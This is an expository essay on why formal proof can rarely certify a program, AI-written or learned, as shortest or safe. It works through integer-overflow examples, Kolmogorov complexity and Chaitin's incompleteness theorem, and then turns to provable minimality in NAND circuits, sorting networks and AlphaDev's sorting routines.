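# The limits of formal proof in certifying AI-written and learned programs as simplest or safest

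## What does it mean to certify a program as simplest or safest?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a computer program behaves as a written specification requires. The idea goes back to the early years of computing, but few people have practised it because it takes far more human labour than programming does, as Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*. AI systems may change that, since they write programs in quantity and can also write proofs. Someone who receives an AI-written program may reasonably want more than evidence that it seemed to work, and might ask for a proof that it is the simplest program for its job, or that it is safe. Whether anyone can supply either proof depends on what "simplest" and "safe" mean.

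A program here is a finite text that a computer can run, which takes an input and either produces an output or runs forever. A *generated program* is source code that an AI system has written, and tools built for human-written code work on it unchanged. A *learned program* is a trained neural network, whose behaviour comes from numerical weights adjusted during training. For example, a generated program that strips the minus sign from a number will probably contain a line that tests whether the number is negative. A tiny network can do the same job by adding max(0, x) to max(0, −x), which is exactly right if its weights are exactly 1 and −1. Training would more likely produce a weight such as 0.9998, and nothing in the network would label which weights handle the minus sign.

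*Simplest* could mean easiest to read, fastest, or least likely to puzzle whoever maintains the code. The mathematical theory takes it to mean shortest, because length can be counted. A program is *minimal* if no shorter program in the same language has the same behaviour. The definition fixes the language because another language might have a built-in command for computing absolute values, and it fixes the behaviour because a program that always returns 0 would be shorter still but would do a different job. A single shorter program with the same behaviour is enough to show that a program isn't minimal. For example, `return x<0?-x:x;` does the same thing as `if(x<0)return -x;return x;` in fewer characters. Proving that a program is minimal requires ruling out every shorter program, which is also why it is hard to determine Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs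 a given string.

*Safest* is harder to define. Blanchard (2020), in *Introduction to C program proof with Frama-C and its WP plugin*, takes safety to mean that a program behaves correctly when people use it correctly, and adds in a footnote that in other fields a safe system is one that can never injure a human being. No proof tool accepts "never injures anyone" as an input, so in practice people replace "safest" with the yes-or-no question of whether the program meets a given specification. A *specification* is a statement in a formal language of what a program must or must not do. It often has a precondition, which the caller must guarantee, and a postcondition, which the program must then satisfy. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ALGOVERI*, contrast this with a unit test, which checks particular values, for instance that f(3) equals 5, while a specification covers all valid inputs.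 They also note that a verified program is correct only relative to its specification.

### Checking a proof and finding one

A *formal theory* is a fixed set of axioms and rules whose proofs a computer can list and check. An algorithm must be able to decide whether a given statement is an axiom (*Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by one of the rules.

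An early example for a program comes from 1969, when Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, proved something about a routine that divides x by y through repeated subtraction. The claim is that when the routine stops, the quotient q and the remainder r satisfy x = r + y × q, with r smaller than y. The proof has twelve lines, and beside each one Hoare wrote its justification. Line 2 is an instance of the axiom for assigning a value to a variable. Line 12 follows from lines 5 and 11 by the rule for running one piece of program after another. Nobody needs to understand division to check line 12; it is enough to compare the shapes of three pieces of text. (The words "when the routine stops" matter. If y is 0 the loop subtracts nothing, forever, and the theorem is still true, because it concerns only runs that finish.)

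A *proof checker* is a program that makes such comparisons and accepts or rejects a proposed proof. Its core, which applies the rules, is called the kernel. Many AI-written proofs are now written in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker.

Suber, in *Gödel's Proof*, warns readers not to confuse checking a proof with finding one, because a theory of this kind has an effective test for whether a text is a proof, but usually none for whether a statement has a proof. It is always possible to search by brute force, generating every text of one character, then every text of two, and so on, and running the checker on each. The search will eventually find a proof if one exists, but otherwise it runs forever, so someone still waiting cannot tell whether a proof exists. It is also hopelessly slow, since an alphabet of 100 characters yields 10<sup>100</sup> texts of fifty characters.

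AI-written proofs are usable only because of this asymmetry. The system searching for a proof can guess, make mistakes and use methods that no one understands, because the checker applies the same test to whatever the system produces.

A theory or verifier is *sound* if everything it certifies is true, and *complete* if it certifies everything that is true in its domain. Either property is trivial to get alone, since a verifier that rejects every program is sound and one that accepts every program is complete. It is hard to build a sound verifier that certifies enough programs to be useful.

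### The absolute value of a 32-bit integer

Here is a function in C that returns the absolute value of a whole number:

```
int abs(int x) {
    if (x < 0) return -x;
    return x;
}
```

The specification is that the result is never negative. On most machines an `int` has 32 bits, so there are 4,294,967,296 possible inputs. Half of the bit patterns represent negative numbers, and the other half represent zero and the positive numbers. The range therefore runs from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, and the lowest number has no positive counterpart. If arithmetic wraps around at the end of the range, negating that number gives the same number back, so the function fails only on this input.

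The probability that a million inputs drawn uniformly at random will all miss the bug is (1 − 1/4,294,967,296)<sup>1,000,000</sup>, or about 99.98%. This figure applies only to blind testing, because a tester who knows how computers store integers would try the lowest value first and find the bug at once. But plenty of programmers have not thought of it. OpenJDK's *add Math.absExact*, a proposal for a version of the function that raises an error on the bad input, calls the behaviour "surprising, but true". According to documentation in the Chromium source repository, programmers apply `Math.abs` to random integers to make them positive, and very occasionally get a negative one.

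A proof of the specification has two cases. If x is zero or more, the function returns x, which meets the specification. If x is negative, the function returns −x, which must be positive and fit in 32 bits. It does unless x is −2,147,483,648, so the proof fails for that value.

Blanchard works through this example with Frama-C, a tool for analysing C code, and its proof plugin WP. At first the tool marks everything as proved, because by default it does not check for arithmetic overflow. Once Blanchard switches that check on, the tool reaches its time limit without proving that −x stays in range, so the result is "unknown" rather than "no". The verifier in CppVerify's *Your first verified function* is more helpful, because it rejects the unrestricted function and prints the lowest integer as a counterexample. With either tool, the proof goes through once a precondition excludes the lowest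 integer.

The precondition makes the caller responsible for avoiding the forbidden value. If the caller violates it, the tool's later results can be misleading. In one of Blanchard's variations, a program calls `abs` first on the forbidden value and then on an arbitrary number `a`. The tool flags the first call but then continues as if the precondition had held, and so assumes that the lowest integer is smaller than itself. Anything can be proved from a false assumption, so the tool passes the second call even though `a` could also be the forbidden value.

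Dafny, a language designed for verification, gives a different result for nearly the same code. Its integers have no upper or lower limit, so every negative number has a positive counterpart, and the verifier accepts the function for all inputs with no precondition. Both verdicts are correct because the two tools use different arithmetic. Hoare had already listed three ways a machine might treat overflow, with an axiom for each, and observed that a result proved from an axiom may not hold on a machine that violates it. His versions concern non-negative integers, but they carry over easily to this case.

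| Arithmetic | Result for −2,147,483,648 | Is "never negative" true? |
|---|---|---|
| No limits (Dafny) | 2,147,483,648 | Yes |
| Wraps round (Java's `Math.abs`) | −2,147,483,648 | No |
| Sticks at the largest value | 2,147,483,647 | Yes, though the answer is off by one |
| Halts with an error (Java's `absExact`) | None | Yes, for every run that returns a result |

(C has no row because its standard leaves the result of such an overflow undefined.)

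Experts have missed the same gap. *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) describes a binary search, the standard method for finding an entry in a sorted list, that Jon Bentley had proved correct and then tested in a well-known textbook. The code finds the midpoint of a range by adding its two ends and halving the sum. This is correct for ideal integers, but with 32-bit integers the sum can overflow once the list has about a billion entries. Bloch's own version, in Java's standard library, had the bug for about nine years. SBV, a library that passes questions about a program to an automatic solver, reports the overflow when the user models the midpoint with 32-bit numbers. Arithmetic is one part of what verification specialists call the *trusted base*, which is everything that must be right for a proof to apply to the running system, including the checker, the compiler, the runtime, the hardware and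 the model of the environment.

The example has a second weakness, unrelated to overflow. A function that ignores its input and returns 0 also satisfies "the result is never negative". The Dafny guide makes this point and then strengthens the postcondition to require that the result be non-negative and equal either x or −x, which rules out the constant function. If someone had asked an AI system for the shortest program that meets the original specification, a function that always returns 0 would have been a correct answer.

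### Three kinds of limit

"You can't prove that" has at least three meanings, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Saying that programs cannot be certified as simplest or safest may mean that the question is *undecidable*, which is to say that no algorithm answers it correctly for every program. For any single program the answer is either yes or no, so either the algorithm that just prints "yes" or the one that just prints "no" is correct, though it may be hard to know which. An undecidability theorem therefore does not show that a particular program is beyond certification, and the proof for the absolute-value function took only one short paragraph.

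It may mean instead that some true statement has no proof. According to the first incompleteness theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2013) states it, any consistent formal system that can carry out a certain amount of arithmetic has statements in its own language that it can neither prove nor disprove. Whether a statement is provable therefore depends on the theory. A stronger theory may well prove it, in the extreme case by adopting it as an axiom, but then someone must justify believing the axiom.

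It may also mean that a proof exists but would take too long to find or carry out. Running `abs` on all 4,294,967,296 inputs is a crude but valid proof for that machine, and takes about four seconds at a billion runs a second. A function of two such integers has 2<sup>64</sup> input pairs, so the same method would take about 585 years. A good argument avoids the enumeration, as splitting into positive and negative cases did above, but a person or program has to find that argument. Kurt Gödel raised the general question in a letter to John von Neumann in March 1956. He asked how fast the work of deciding whether a formula has a proof of length n must grow with n, and thought that growth in proportion to n, or even to n², would have the greatest consequences for mathematics. Urquhart (2010), in *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory*, notes that one can read the letter as the first formulation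 of P versus NP, the still open problem of whether every answer that is quick to check is also quick to find.

These limits look much the same to the user. Zhao and colleagues explain that the solvers behind tools such as Dafny may run forever or return "unknown" when a formula falls outside the fragments of logic that an algorithm can decide. A solver may also stop because the proof is too long for the time allowed, or because the theory contains no proof. Blanchard's tool ran out of time on −x because the claim was false.

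## Can a system prove that a program is the shortest for its job?

An attempt to prove that a program is minimal can fail because no proof exists. Every sound formal theory has a length beyond which it cannot prove any program minimal, even though longer minimal programs exist.

Singh (2020), in *On Proving a Program Shortest*, begins with a table that assigns a digit to each whole number from 1 to 20, starting 1, 5, 2, 5, 2, 6. A program could store the twenty digits. It could also compute them all by multiplying n by 3.7, subtracting 2, dropping the fraction and taking the remainder on division by 7. In Python, this takes fourteen characters, `int(3.7*n-2)%7`. The formula shows that the stored table is not minimal, but it does not show whether an even shorter program exists, which is Singh's next question.

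### Kolmogorov complexity

The theory is simplest for programs that take no input and print a string of bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. A million repetitions of 1101 have low complexity because a short loop prints them. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin gives the digits of π as another example in *The Limits of Reason*, since a fairly short program can produce any number of them. The shortest program for a million digits with no pattern is about as long as the digits themselves, because it has to contain them.

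Most strings are patternless in this sense. There are 2<sup>n</sup> strings of n bits but fewer than 2<sup>n−20</sup> programs shorter than n − 20 bits, so fewer than one string in a million has a program more than 20 bits shorter than the string itself.

K depends on the language, but only up to a constant. Suppose a Lisp interpreter written in C is 50,000 bits long. Attaching any Lisp program to it as data gives a C program that does the same thing. So for every string x, K<sub>C</sub>(x) ≤ K<sub>Lisp</sub>(x) + 50,000, and a C interpreter written in Lisp gives the reverse inequality with its own constant. Chaitin (1982), in *Gödel's Theorem and Information*, compares the choice of computer to the choice of origin in a coordinate system. The comparison is slightly loose, because moving an origin shifts every point equally, while a change of language may shift one string by 50,000 bits and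 another by none. The constant hardly matters for a string of a billion bits, but it can be much larger than a program of a few hundred characters.

### Upper bounds are easy and lower bounds are not

Running a 5,000-bit program that prints x shows that K(x) is at most 5,000. A computer can improve this bound on its own by running all programs in parallel, a few steps of each at a time, and recording the length of the shortest one that has printed x so far. *Are random axioms useful?* (2011) points out that this upper bound decreases with time. It eventually reaches K(x), but nobody can tell when, because some shorter programs will still be running and one of them might still print x.

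A lower bound has to rule out all of those programs, and no algorithm can do that in general. Suppose a program could compute K(x) for any x, and suppose it is a million bits long. Wrap it in a loop that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one with complexity above two million. The loop might need another thousand bits, of which 21 are enough to write the number two million in binary. Strings that complex exist, by the counting above, so the loop finds one and prints it. But then a program of about 1,001,000 bits has printed a string that no program of two million bits or fewer can print, so there was no such program to begin with. (This is Berry's paradox put to work. "The first number that nobody can name in under a billion words" is a phrase that names it in far fewer.)

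An approximation helps less than one might hope. Suppose an algorithm lists possible values for K(x) and always includes the right one. Teutsch and Zimand (2014) report in *On approximate decidability of minimal programs* that, at all but finitely many string lengths, the list for some string must include a fixed fraction of all the possible values.

The same kind of loop shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it is minimal. Singh assumes that such an algorithm exists and builds a search program that uses it to find the first minimal program longer than k bits, then runs that program. Writing down k takes only about log<sub>2</sub> k bits, so for large k the search program is far shorter than the program it finds. Both do the same job, which contradicts the minimality of the longer one.

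This undecidability result leaves open the possibility that every minimal program has its own proof, each needing a new idea. Singh concludes that there is no general way to prove minimality, but one step of that argument, which Chaitin's argument avoids, has a program check whether any shorter program does the same job. No algorithm can check that for all programs.

### Chaitin's theorem

Take a sound formal theory that can express statements of the form "program p is minimal". Write a search program that does the following.

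1. It goes through all the theory's proofs by brute force, shortest first.
2. It ignores every theorem except those of the form "program p is minimal" where p is longer than the search program itself.
3. When it finds the first such theorem, it stops searching, runs p, and from then on does whatever p does.

Suppose the search program is 8,000 bits long, or about 1,000 characters, including the axioms, the rules and the checker. If the theory proved that some longer program was minimal, the search program would find the first such proof, say for a program p of 9,000 bits, and then behave exactly as p does. The search program would then do the same job as p in only 8,000 bits, so p would not be minimal. Since the theory is sound, it cannot prove something false. It therefore contains no proof of minimality for any program longer than 8,000 bits, and the search program searches forever.

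Step 2 requires the search program to contain its own length. The programmer can easily arrange this by leaving a blank field of fixed width, writing the rest, counting the characters and filling in the total. Chaitin's December 1996 lecture *Elegant Lisp Programs* presents this as the main contrast with Gödel's proof, since the program needs only its length, while Gödel's proof needs a statement that refers to itself completely. A program has no room for a literal copy of itself, but a length of 8,000 takes up only 13 binary digits.

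Chaitin wanted to run the argument on a real computer and to know the constant exactly. He calls a Lisp expression elegant if no smaller expression has the same value. He treats the theory as a black box, itself a Lisp expression, that runs forever and occasionally outputs an expression it has proved elegant. A wrapper around the box carries out the search. Ordinary Lisp could not run this search, because evaluating an endless process never returns a result. So he added a function, `try`, which runs an expression for a limited time and returns whatever it has output so far. The wrapper calls `try` with longer and longer limits. He had the proof in words in 1970 and, by his own account, needed a quarter of a century for the programming.

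The wrapper is 410 characters long, so a theory whose Lisp expression has N characters cannot prove that any expression longer than N + 410 characters is elegant. Singh gives a related bound by Chaitin for strings. A theory of N bits in Lisp cannot prove that any particular string has complexity above N + 2,359 bits. Both constants come from Chaitin's versions of Lisp and would differ in another language.

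With a limit of 8,000 bits, the theory can certify only finitely many minimal programs, since there are fewer than 2<sup>8001</sup> programs that short. That bound has over 2,400 digits, so the number certified could still be large. But there are infinitely many different jobs, each with at least one minimal program, so all but finitely many minimal programs lack a proof of minimality in this theory. The theorem also doesn't guarantee proofs below the limit, and few may exist there except for very small programs that exhaustive search can settle.

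A similar search program gives the corresponding limit for strings. It looks for a proof that some string has high complexity, then prints that string. According to *On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (2016), the theory need only be consistent and contain a little arithmetic. The paper also shows that an algorithm can compute a valid limit from the theory, but that no algorithm can produce, for every such theory, a specific string whose complexity exceeds the limit.

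Coin tosses can almost certainly produce a string whose complexity exceeds the theory's limit, which the algorithm cannot do. If the limit is 8,000 bits and we record 8,100 coin tosses, the probability that some program of 8,000 bits or fewer prints the resulting string is less than one in 2<sup>99</sup>. The statement that the string's complexity exceeds 8,000 bits is therefore almost certainly true, but it certainly has no proof in the theory. Chaitin's 1982 paper gives this example, and *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) makes the same point about set theory with a complexity of 100,000. A proof is the wrong kind of evidence to ask for here, since the grounds for believing the statement are statistical and very strong.

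### Programs that take inputs

Chaitin's elegant expressions have a single value, but most useful programs take inputs. Two such programs behave the same if they run forever on the same inputs and give the same output on all others. The search program needs only a small change to cover this case. Given an input x, it first searches for its proof without using x, and once it has found p, it runs p on x. Repeating the search on every run makes it extremely slow, but minimality depends only on length.

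The blank-field trick depends on the details of the language, but Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938 can replace it in any ordinary general-purpose language. *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem* (Raatikainen, 1998) uses the form in which, for any computable procedure f that turns one program into another, some program e computes the same function as f(e). If f turns each program p into one that searches for certified programs longer than p, then e behaves like the search program whose threshold is e's own length.

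The result for functions is older than Chaitin's theorem and does not mention proofs. Teutsch and Zimand credit Blum (1967) and Schaefer's 1998 survey of minimal indices with the fact that no algorithm can list infinitely many shortest programs and nothing else. (An index is a program's place in a numbered list of all programs, and it is minimal if no earlier program computes the same function.) If such an algorithm existed, we could write a program that ran it until it listed a program longer than ours, and then imitated that longer program. The longer program would then not be the shortest for its function, which is a contradiction.

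A sound theory is one way to produce such a list, but the argument does not depend on where the list comes from. Suppose an AI system with fixed weights declares certain programs minimal and is never wrong, whether or not it gives reasons. Some finite program reproduces the system, weights included, and the length of that program plus a constant is an upper limit on the length of the programs the system can declare minimal. For a large network this limit would be enormous, so it would hardly matter in practice. Whether such a system could exist and give a useful range of verdicts, and how anyone else would know that it was never wrong, are separate questions.

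These limits on proving that a program is minimal don't apply to every programming language. Teutsch and Zimand mention Friedberg numberings, in which every computable function has exactly one program. Every program in such a language is minimal, so certifying it is trivial. But no algorithm can translate ordinary programs into the language, or even calculate how long the translations would be, and the theorems about minimal programs require at least that the lengths be calculable.

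Recognising minimal programs is also harder for functions than for strings. With a device that correctly answered every question about whether a program halts, one could compute K(x) by discarding the shorter programs that never halt, running the others and checking whether any prints x. The device would not be enough for functions. To show that p is minimal, one must find, for each shorter program, an input on which it behaves differently from p, and the search never ends if no such input exists. The blog post *minimal indices* (2004) places the problem at the second level of the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks problems by how many unbounded searches they nest, and adds that every other problem at that level reduces to it. The halting problem is at the first level.

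Even modest versions of the task are impossible. Suppose an algorithm receives two programs, labels each one minimal or not minimal, and succeeds if at least one label is right. Schaefer proved that no algorithm succeeds on every pair. Teutsch and Zimand extended this result from two programs to any fixed number, for languages into which translation adds at most a constant number of bits. In such a language, any algorithm that labels a thousand programs at a time will get all thousand wrong on some batch.

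A partial remedy exists for strings. An algorithm can take any string and produce a list of candidate programs, one of which is no more than a constant longer than the shortest, and the list grows only with the square of the string's length. For functions, Teutsch and Zimand prove that a list guaranteed to contain the shortest program must be at least about that large, and that in some programming languages its size must grow exponentially with the length of the program. They leave open whether a short list could always contain a nearly shortest program. For both strings and functions, the user cannot tell from the list alone which candidate is the right one.

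### Does the limit measure a theory's information?

In the 1982 paper, Chaitin draws a broader lesson from his theorem, writing that he would like to be able to say that "ten pounds of axioms" can never yield a "twenty-pound theorem". The popular version of this idea is that a theory cannot prove anything that contains more information than the theory itself.

The claim that a theorem cannot be more complex than the axioms that prove it is false for theorems in general. The single axiom that everything equals itself proves that n = n, where n is any million-digit number. If the digits have no pattern, the shortest program that prints this theorem is about as long as the theorem, although the axiom fits on one line. *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability* (Salehi, 2023) recounts that Fallis raised an objection of this kind in 1996, and that Chaitin had conceded the point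 four years earlier. Chaitin fell back on the statement that axioms of complexity N cannot prove that a specific object has complexity substantially greater than N, which, as Salehi remarks, is just the incompleteness theorem again.

Raatikainen thinks the popular reading confuses use and mention. The sentence "K(w) > 1,000,000" can be short even when the string w is very complex. The popular reading compares the complexity of the axioms as text with the complexity of the string the theorem describes, rather than with the complexity of the theorem as text.

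In 2005, Calude and Jürgensen tried to rescue the principle by redefining a sentence's weight as its complexity minus its length. Grenet's *Acceptable Complexity Measures of Theorems* corrected parts of their work and built on it. Salehi objects that every theory proves "if 0 = 1, then φ" for any sentence φ, and that this theorem weighs almost as much as φ, so a heavy enough φ gives a theorem heavier than the principle allows. It is not clear that such a φ exists, because one of Grenet's proofs puts an upper bound on the weight of every well-formed sentence, provable or not. But if that bound holds, the rescue still fails, because the principle excludes no sentences.

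Salehi's more general argument seems decisive against any weighing in whole numbers. A contradiction implies every sentence, so it must weigh at least as much as anything else, and a tautology must weigh no more than anything else. Only finitely many whole numbers lie between these two weights, but there are infinitely many theories of arithmetic of increasing strength, so infinitely many of them must share a weight.

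A more careful reading is only that a theory's limit (the exact point at which its proofs of high complexity stop, rather than N + 410) reflects its power, with no claim about theorems in general. Van Lambalgen disputed this in 1989, arguing, as Raatikainen reports, that infinitely many theories of increasing strength between ordinary arithmetic and set theory have the same limit. He added that nobody knew whether the limit for set theory was higher than that for arithmetic.

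Raatikainen replies that this last question has no definite answer, because the limits depend on how one numbers the programs. He measures a program by its place in the numbering instead of its length, and shows that a suitable numbering can make the limit zero or as large as one likes.

The limit is zero if the programs are numbered so that program 0 searches set theory for a proof of "K(w) > 0", for any w, and prints the w it finds. The recursion theorem lets this program refer to the numbering that includes it. If set theory proved K(w) > 0 for some w, program 0 would print the first such w it found, and K(w) would be 0 for that w. Every sound theory from the weakest arithmetic up to set theory therefore has the limit zero under this numbering. The limit is huge if program 1 prints the theory's axioms, the next billion programs plainly do nothing, and the first program that prints "1"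 comes after them. Elementary arithmetic can then prove that "1" has complexity above a billion, while the axioms have complexity 1.

Raatikainen grants that these numberings are bizarre but denies that any numbering is the natural one. These numberings are also compatible with the rule that changing the language shifts complexity by at most a constant, because the rule doesn't limit the size of the constant, which could be a billion.

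Under an ordinary numbering of programs, a theory can prove that K(w) exceeds n only if it can rule out every program up to number n as a way of printing w. It reaches its limit at the first program that runs forever but that, for all the theory can prove, might stop and print w. (Raatikainen names the first program that runs forever without the theory being able to prove it. That is slightly too strong, since a program that could only ever print 5 doesn't block a proof about 7.) Which program comes first has little to do with how much mathematics the theory can prove. Raatikainen takes Robinson arithmetic, an extremely weak theory, and adds as axioms a finite number of true statements that certain programs never halt. With enough of these axioms, the theory has a higher limit than second-order arithmetic, in which one can develop all ordinary mathematics, yet it still proves hardly any mathematics.

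Chaitin's theorem survives these objections, and so does a related inequality. In the formulation that *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) attributes to Chaitin, a theory whose theorems are all true cannot prove that a string's complexity exceeds the theory's own by more than a constant that does not depend on the theory. This also holds under Raatikainen's numberings, but there the constant is so large that the inequality is uninformative. In Chaitin's Lisp the constant is 410, so the inequality puts a low limit on the complexity that a short theory can prove a string to have.

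The converse does not hold, because a long theory may prove very little. A million axioms of the form n = n, for patternless values of n, would make a theory very long but still weak. N + 410 is not the exact limit either. Raatikainen shows that if Chaitin's construction always gave the exact limit, applying it repeatedly would find all the programs that never halt, and so solve the halting problem.

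The dispute has not quite ended. Chaitin answered Raatikainen by e-mail, and Raatikainen called the reply "rather unsatisfying" in a mailing-list post, *Chaitin* (2001). More recently, *Revisiting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem* (Porter, 2021) proposed a new strategy for vindicating Chaitin, though according to Salehi, Porter describes the resulting statement as significantly weaker than the original principle. The outcome does not matter to anyone who wants a program certified as minimal, since both sides accept that each sound theory has a limit.

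### Adding axioms

If a program p is minimal but the theory cannot prove it, someone can add "p is minimal" as an axiom. The new theory is still sound, and it has a one-line proof that p is minimal. But its search program must contain the new axiom, which includes p, so the search program is longer than p. The limit is now higher than the length of p, but infinitely many minimal programs are still beyond it.

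Some axioms achieve much more for their length. Chaitin's 1982 paper considers the number of programs shorter than N bits that eventually halt, which one can write down in N bits. Given this number, one can run all of those programs in parallel until that many have stopped, and conclude that the others never will. So a single 8,000-bit number would settle the halting of every program shorter than 8,000 bits, and with it the exact complexity of every string that any of them prints, although the computation would take unimaginably long. (It would not settle minimality for programs that take inputs, for the reason given above.)

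No general method can calculate the number, and Chaitin imagines God supplying it. If the value is too low, the theory will imply that some program never halts when in fact it does.

In *The Limits of Reason*, Chaitin recommends that mathematicians add new axioms more freely, as physicists add new laws when experience supports them. That may be good advice for mathematics, but it does little for certification. An axiom that p is minimal would need independent support, and it is hard to see what could provide that for a lower bound on program length, except in special cases such as the coin tosses.

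Adding finitely many true axioms does not remove the limit, and neither does adding an infinite set that an algorithm can list, because the search program needs only the list. *Are random axioms useful?* considers adding axioms to arithmetic that give the exact complexity of every string. The resulting theory is equivalent to arithmetic plus all true universal statements, which are statements that every number passes some mechanical test. There is no limit on the complexity this theory can prove, but no algorithm can list or recognise its axioms, so nobody could write a proof checker for it.

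## When can minimality be proved?

Chaitin's theorem concerns languages that can express any program. In more limited languages, people do prove programs minimal, usually by checking that no shorter program behaves the same way. This is possible because there are only finitely many shorter programs, and an algorithm can decide whether each one behaves like the original.

No such algorithm exists for ordinary programming languages, but logic circuits meet both conditions. A circuit without loops always produces an output, and if two circuits each have n inputs that can be 0 or 1, running both on all 2<sup>n</sup> input combinations shows whether they are equivalent.

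### Exclusive-or from NAND gates

A NAND gate takes two bits and outputs 0 if both are 1, and otherwise 1. Exclusive-or, or XOR, outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Four NAND gates are enough to compute it:

```
a = NAND(x, y)
b = NAND(x, a)
c = NAND(y, a)
output = NAND(b, c)
```

We can find out whether three gates are enough by checking every possible circuit. The first gate can read x twice, y twice, or one of each, which is 3 choices. The second gate can also read the first gate's output, so it has 6 choices, and by the same reasoning the third has 10. That makes 3 × 6 × 10 = 180 circuits, which covers those with one or two gates as well, since one can always add a gate whose output isn't used. None of the 180 computes XOR, so the minimum is four gates.

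Another proof avoids the list. XOR is 0 on the inputs 00 and 11, so both signals entering the last gate must be 1 on each of those inputs. But x and y are 0 on 00, and the first gate outputs 0 on 11 whatever it reads. The last gate must therefore read the second gate twice, which inverts it. The second gate must then be 0 on 01 and 10, so by the same reasoning it must read the first gate twice. The two inversions cancel, so the circuit has the same output as the first gate, which is 1 on 00 instead of the required 0.

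There are about 9.3 trillion circuits with ten gates, and a computer listing a billion a second would finish in under three hours. It would need nearly 10<sup>18</sup> years to list the approximately 2.7 × 10<sup>34</sup> circuits with twenty gates.

A SAT solver can often avoid listing every circuit. It takes a formula in true-or-false variables and looks for values that make it true. To test whether three NAND gates can compute XOR, the formula uses 19 variables for the wiring, one for each pair of signals that each gate might read. Another 12 variables record the output of each gate on each of the four inputs. The formula requires every gate to read some pair and output the NAND of that pair, and the last gate to output 0, 1, 1, 0. Any solution would be a three-gate circuit for XOR.

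When a partial choice leads to a contradiction, the solver adds a constraint that excludes every circuit containing that choice. For example, the constraint "the last gate does not read x" removes 72 of the 180 circuits. If there is no solution, the added constraints eventually contradict each other, and the recorded list of them is a certificate that no smaller circuit exists. A separate checker can confirm that each constraint follows from earlier ones, so readers don't have to trust the solver, though they must still trust that the formula was written correctly. The certificate may also be enormous.

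### Sorting nine numbers

A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparators, each of which puts the numbers on two particular wires in order. A network sorts every input if it sorts every input made of zeros and ones, so 512 tests are enough to check a network with nine wires. Nine wires allow 36 different comparators, so there are about 2 × 10<sup>37</sup> sequences of 24 comparators.

*Twenty-Five Comparators is Optimal when Sorting Nine Inputs (and Twenty-Nine for Ten)* (2014) settled how few comparators can sort nine inputs, a question open since 1964. Its search builds networks one comparator at a time and discards a network when another of the same size is at least as good. This means that, after some relabelling of wires, every pattern of zeros and ones that can leave the kept network can also leave the discarded one. Any comparators that would turn the discarded network into a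 sorting network would then, suitably relabelled, do the same for the kept one. The case of ten inputs needed no further search. By an older inequality, a tenth input requires at least log<sub>2</sub> 9 more comparators, rounded up to 4, so ten inputs need at least 29, and a network with 29 was already known.

The nine-input search took more than ten years of computing time on a parallel cluster, and a mistake in the search program could have discarded a smaller network. *Formalizing Size-Optimal Sorting Networks* (2015) expresses the theory in Coq, a proof checker, and extracts from it a program that verifies the claim. The program checks each discard recorded in the log of the original search. This takes far less computation than repeating the search because the log already supplies the relabelling. A false log entry could make the verification fail but could not make it accept a false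 result.

At first the checker could only handle eight inputs. *Optimizing a Certified Proof Checker for a Large-Scale Computer-Generated Proof* (2015) reports changes that made it several orders of magnitude faster. It then confirmed the result for nine inputs.

### Superoptimizers and AlphaDev

A compiler improves code by applying a set of rules that don't guarantee the best possible result. A superoptimizer searches for the shortest or fastest sequence of machine instructions that does the same job. Some superoptimizers, such as Stoke, search by making random changes, but failing to find further improvements this way doesn't prove that none exist. Proving minimality requires an exhaustive search or a certificate like the one above.

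DeepMind's AlphaDev used reinforcement learning to look for short routines that sort a handful of numbers (Mankowitz and Michi 2023, *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*). Its routines are now part of a standard C++ library. *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels* (Ullrich and Hack 2024) describes a later, more conventional search that ran on a notebook computer and could also prove lower bounds.

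The obvious way to sort three numbers is to translate a three-comparator network into machine code. With conditional moves, which copy a number only if the last comparison came out a certain way, each comparator takes four instructions, so the total is twelve. AlphaDev found a routine with eleven. Ullrich and Hack report that AlphaDev's developers claimed to have checked, in a three-day exhaustive search, that no shorter routine exists. Ullrich and Hack confirmed this with their own search, which found 5,602 routines of eleven instructions.

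The instruction counts below leave out loading the numbers from memory and storing them again. For sorting four numbers, a two-week exhaustive search of 19-instruction routines found none that worked. The minimum is therefore 20, which the standard sorting network already achieves, so AlphaDev could not have shortened it. Nobody has proved a minimum for five numbers, because the search had to discard candidates using a rule of thumb that may also discard the best ones.

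| Instructions allowed | Numbers sorted | Standard network | Shortest found | Proved shortest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional moves | 3 | 12 | 11 | Yes |
| Conditional moves | 4 | 20 | 20 | Yes |
| Conditional moves | 5 | 36 | about 33 | No |
| Minimum and maximum | 3 | 9 | 8 | Yes |
| Minimum and maximum | 4 | 15 | 15 | Yes |
| Minimum and maximum | 5 | 27 | 26 | No |

There are about 10<sup>40</sup> conditional-move programs of 20 instructions, so even the exhaustive search needed shortcuts. The most important was to run each partial program on every ordering of the numbers and, when several left the same register contents in every case, keep only one. The others could be discarded safely because any instructions that complete one of these programs also complete the rest.

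Because comparing and moving are separate instructions, testing a routine only on zeros and ones is not enough. Ullrich and Hack test each routine on all orderings of distinct numbers, 24 of them for four numbers, and infer that a routine that passes is correct on every input. That inference can fail when two numbers are equal. For example, a routine for two numbers might copy the smaller into a spare register, using one instruction for "less" and another for "greater", and later copy it back. It sorts (1, 2) and (2, 1) but can turn (5, 5) into (0, 5), because neither instruction copies anything and the spare register still holds 0. Some of the 5,602 routines might have this fault. The lower bounds still hold, because leaving out ties can only let more candidates pass, and no 19-instruction candidate passed. The standard network for four numbers and the eleven-instruction routine that Ullrich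 and Hack print both handle ties correctly.

In *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (2023), Cassio Neri disputed AlphaDev's claim. Ullrich and Hack describe one of his shorter routines as containing a loop and another as using more complex instructions. The two results can both be correct, because a program is minimal only relative to a language.

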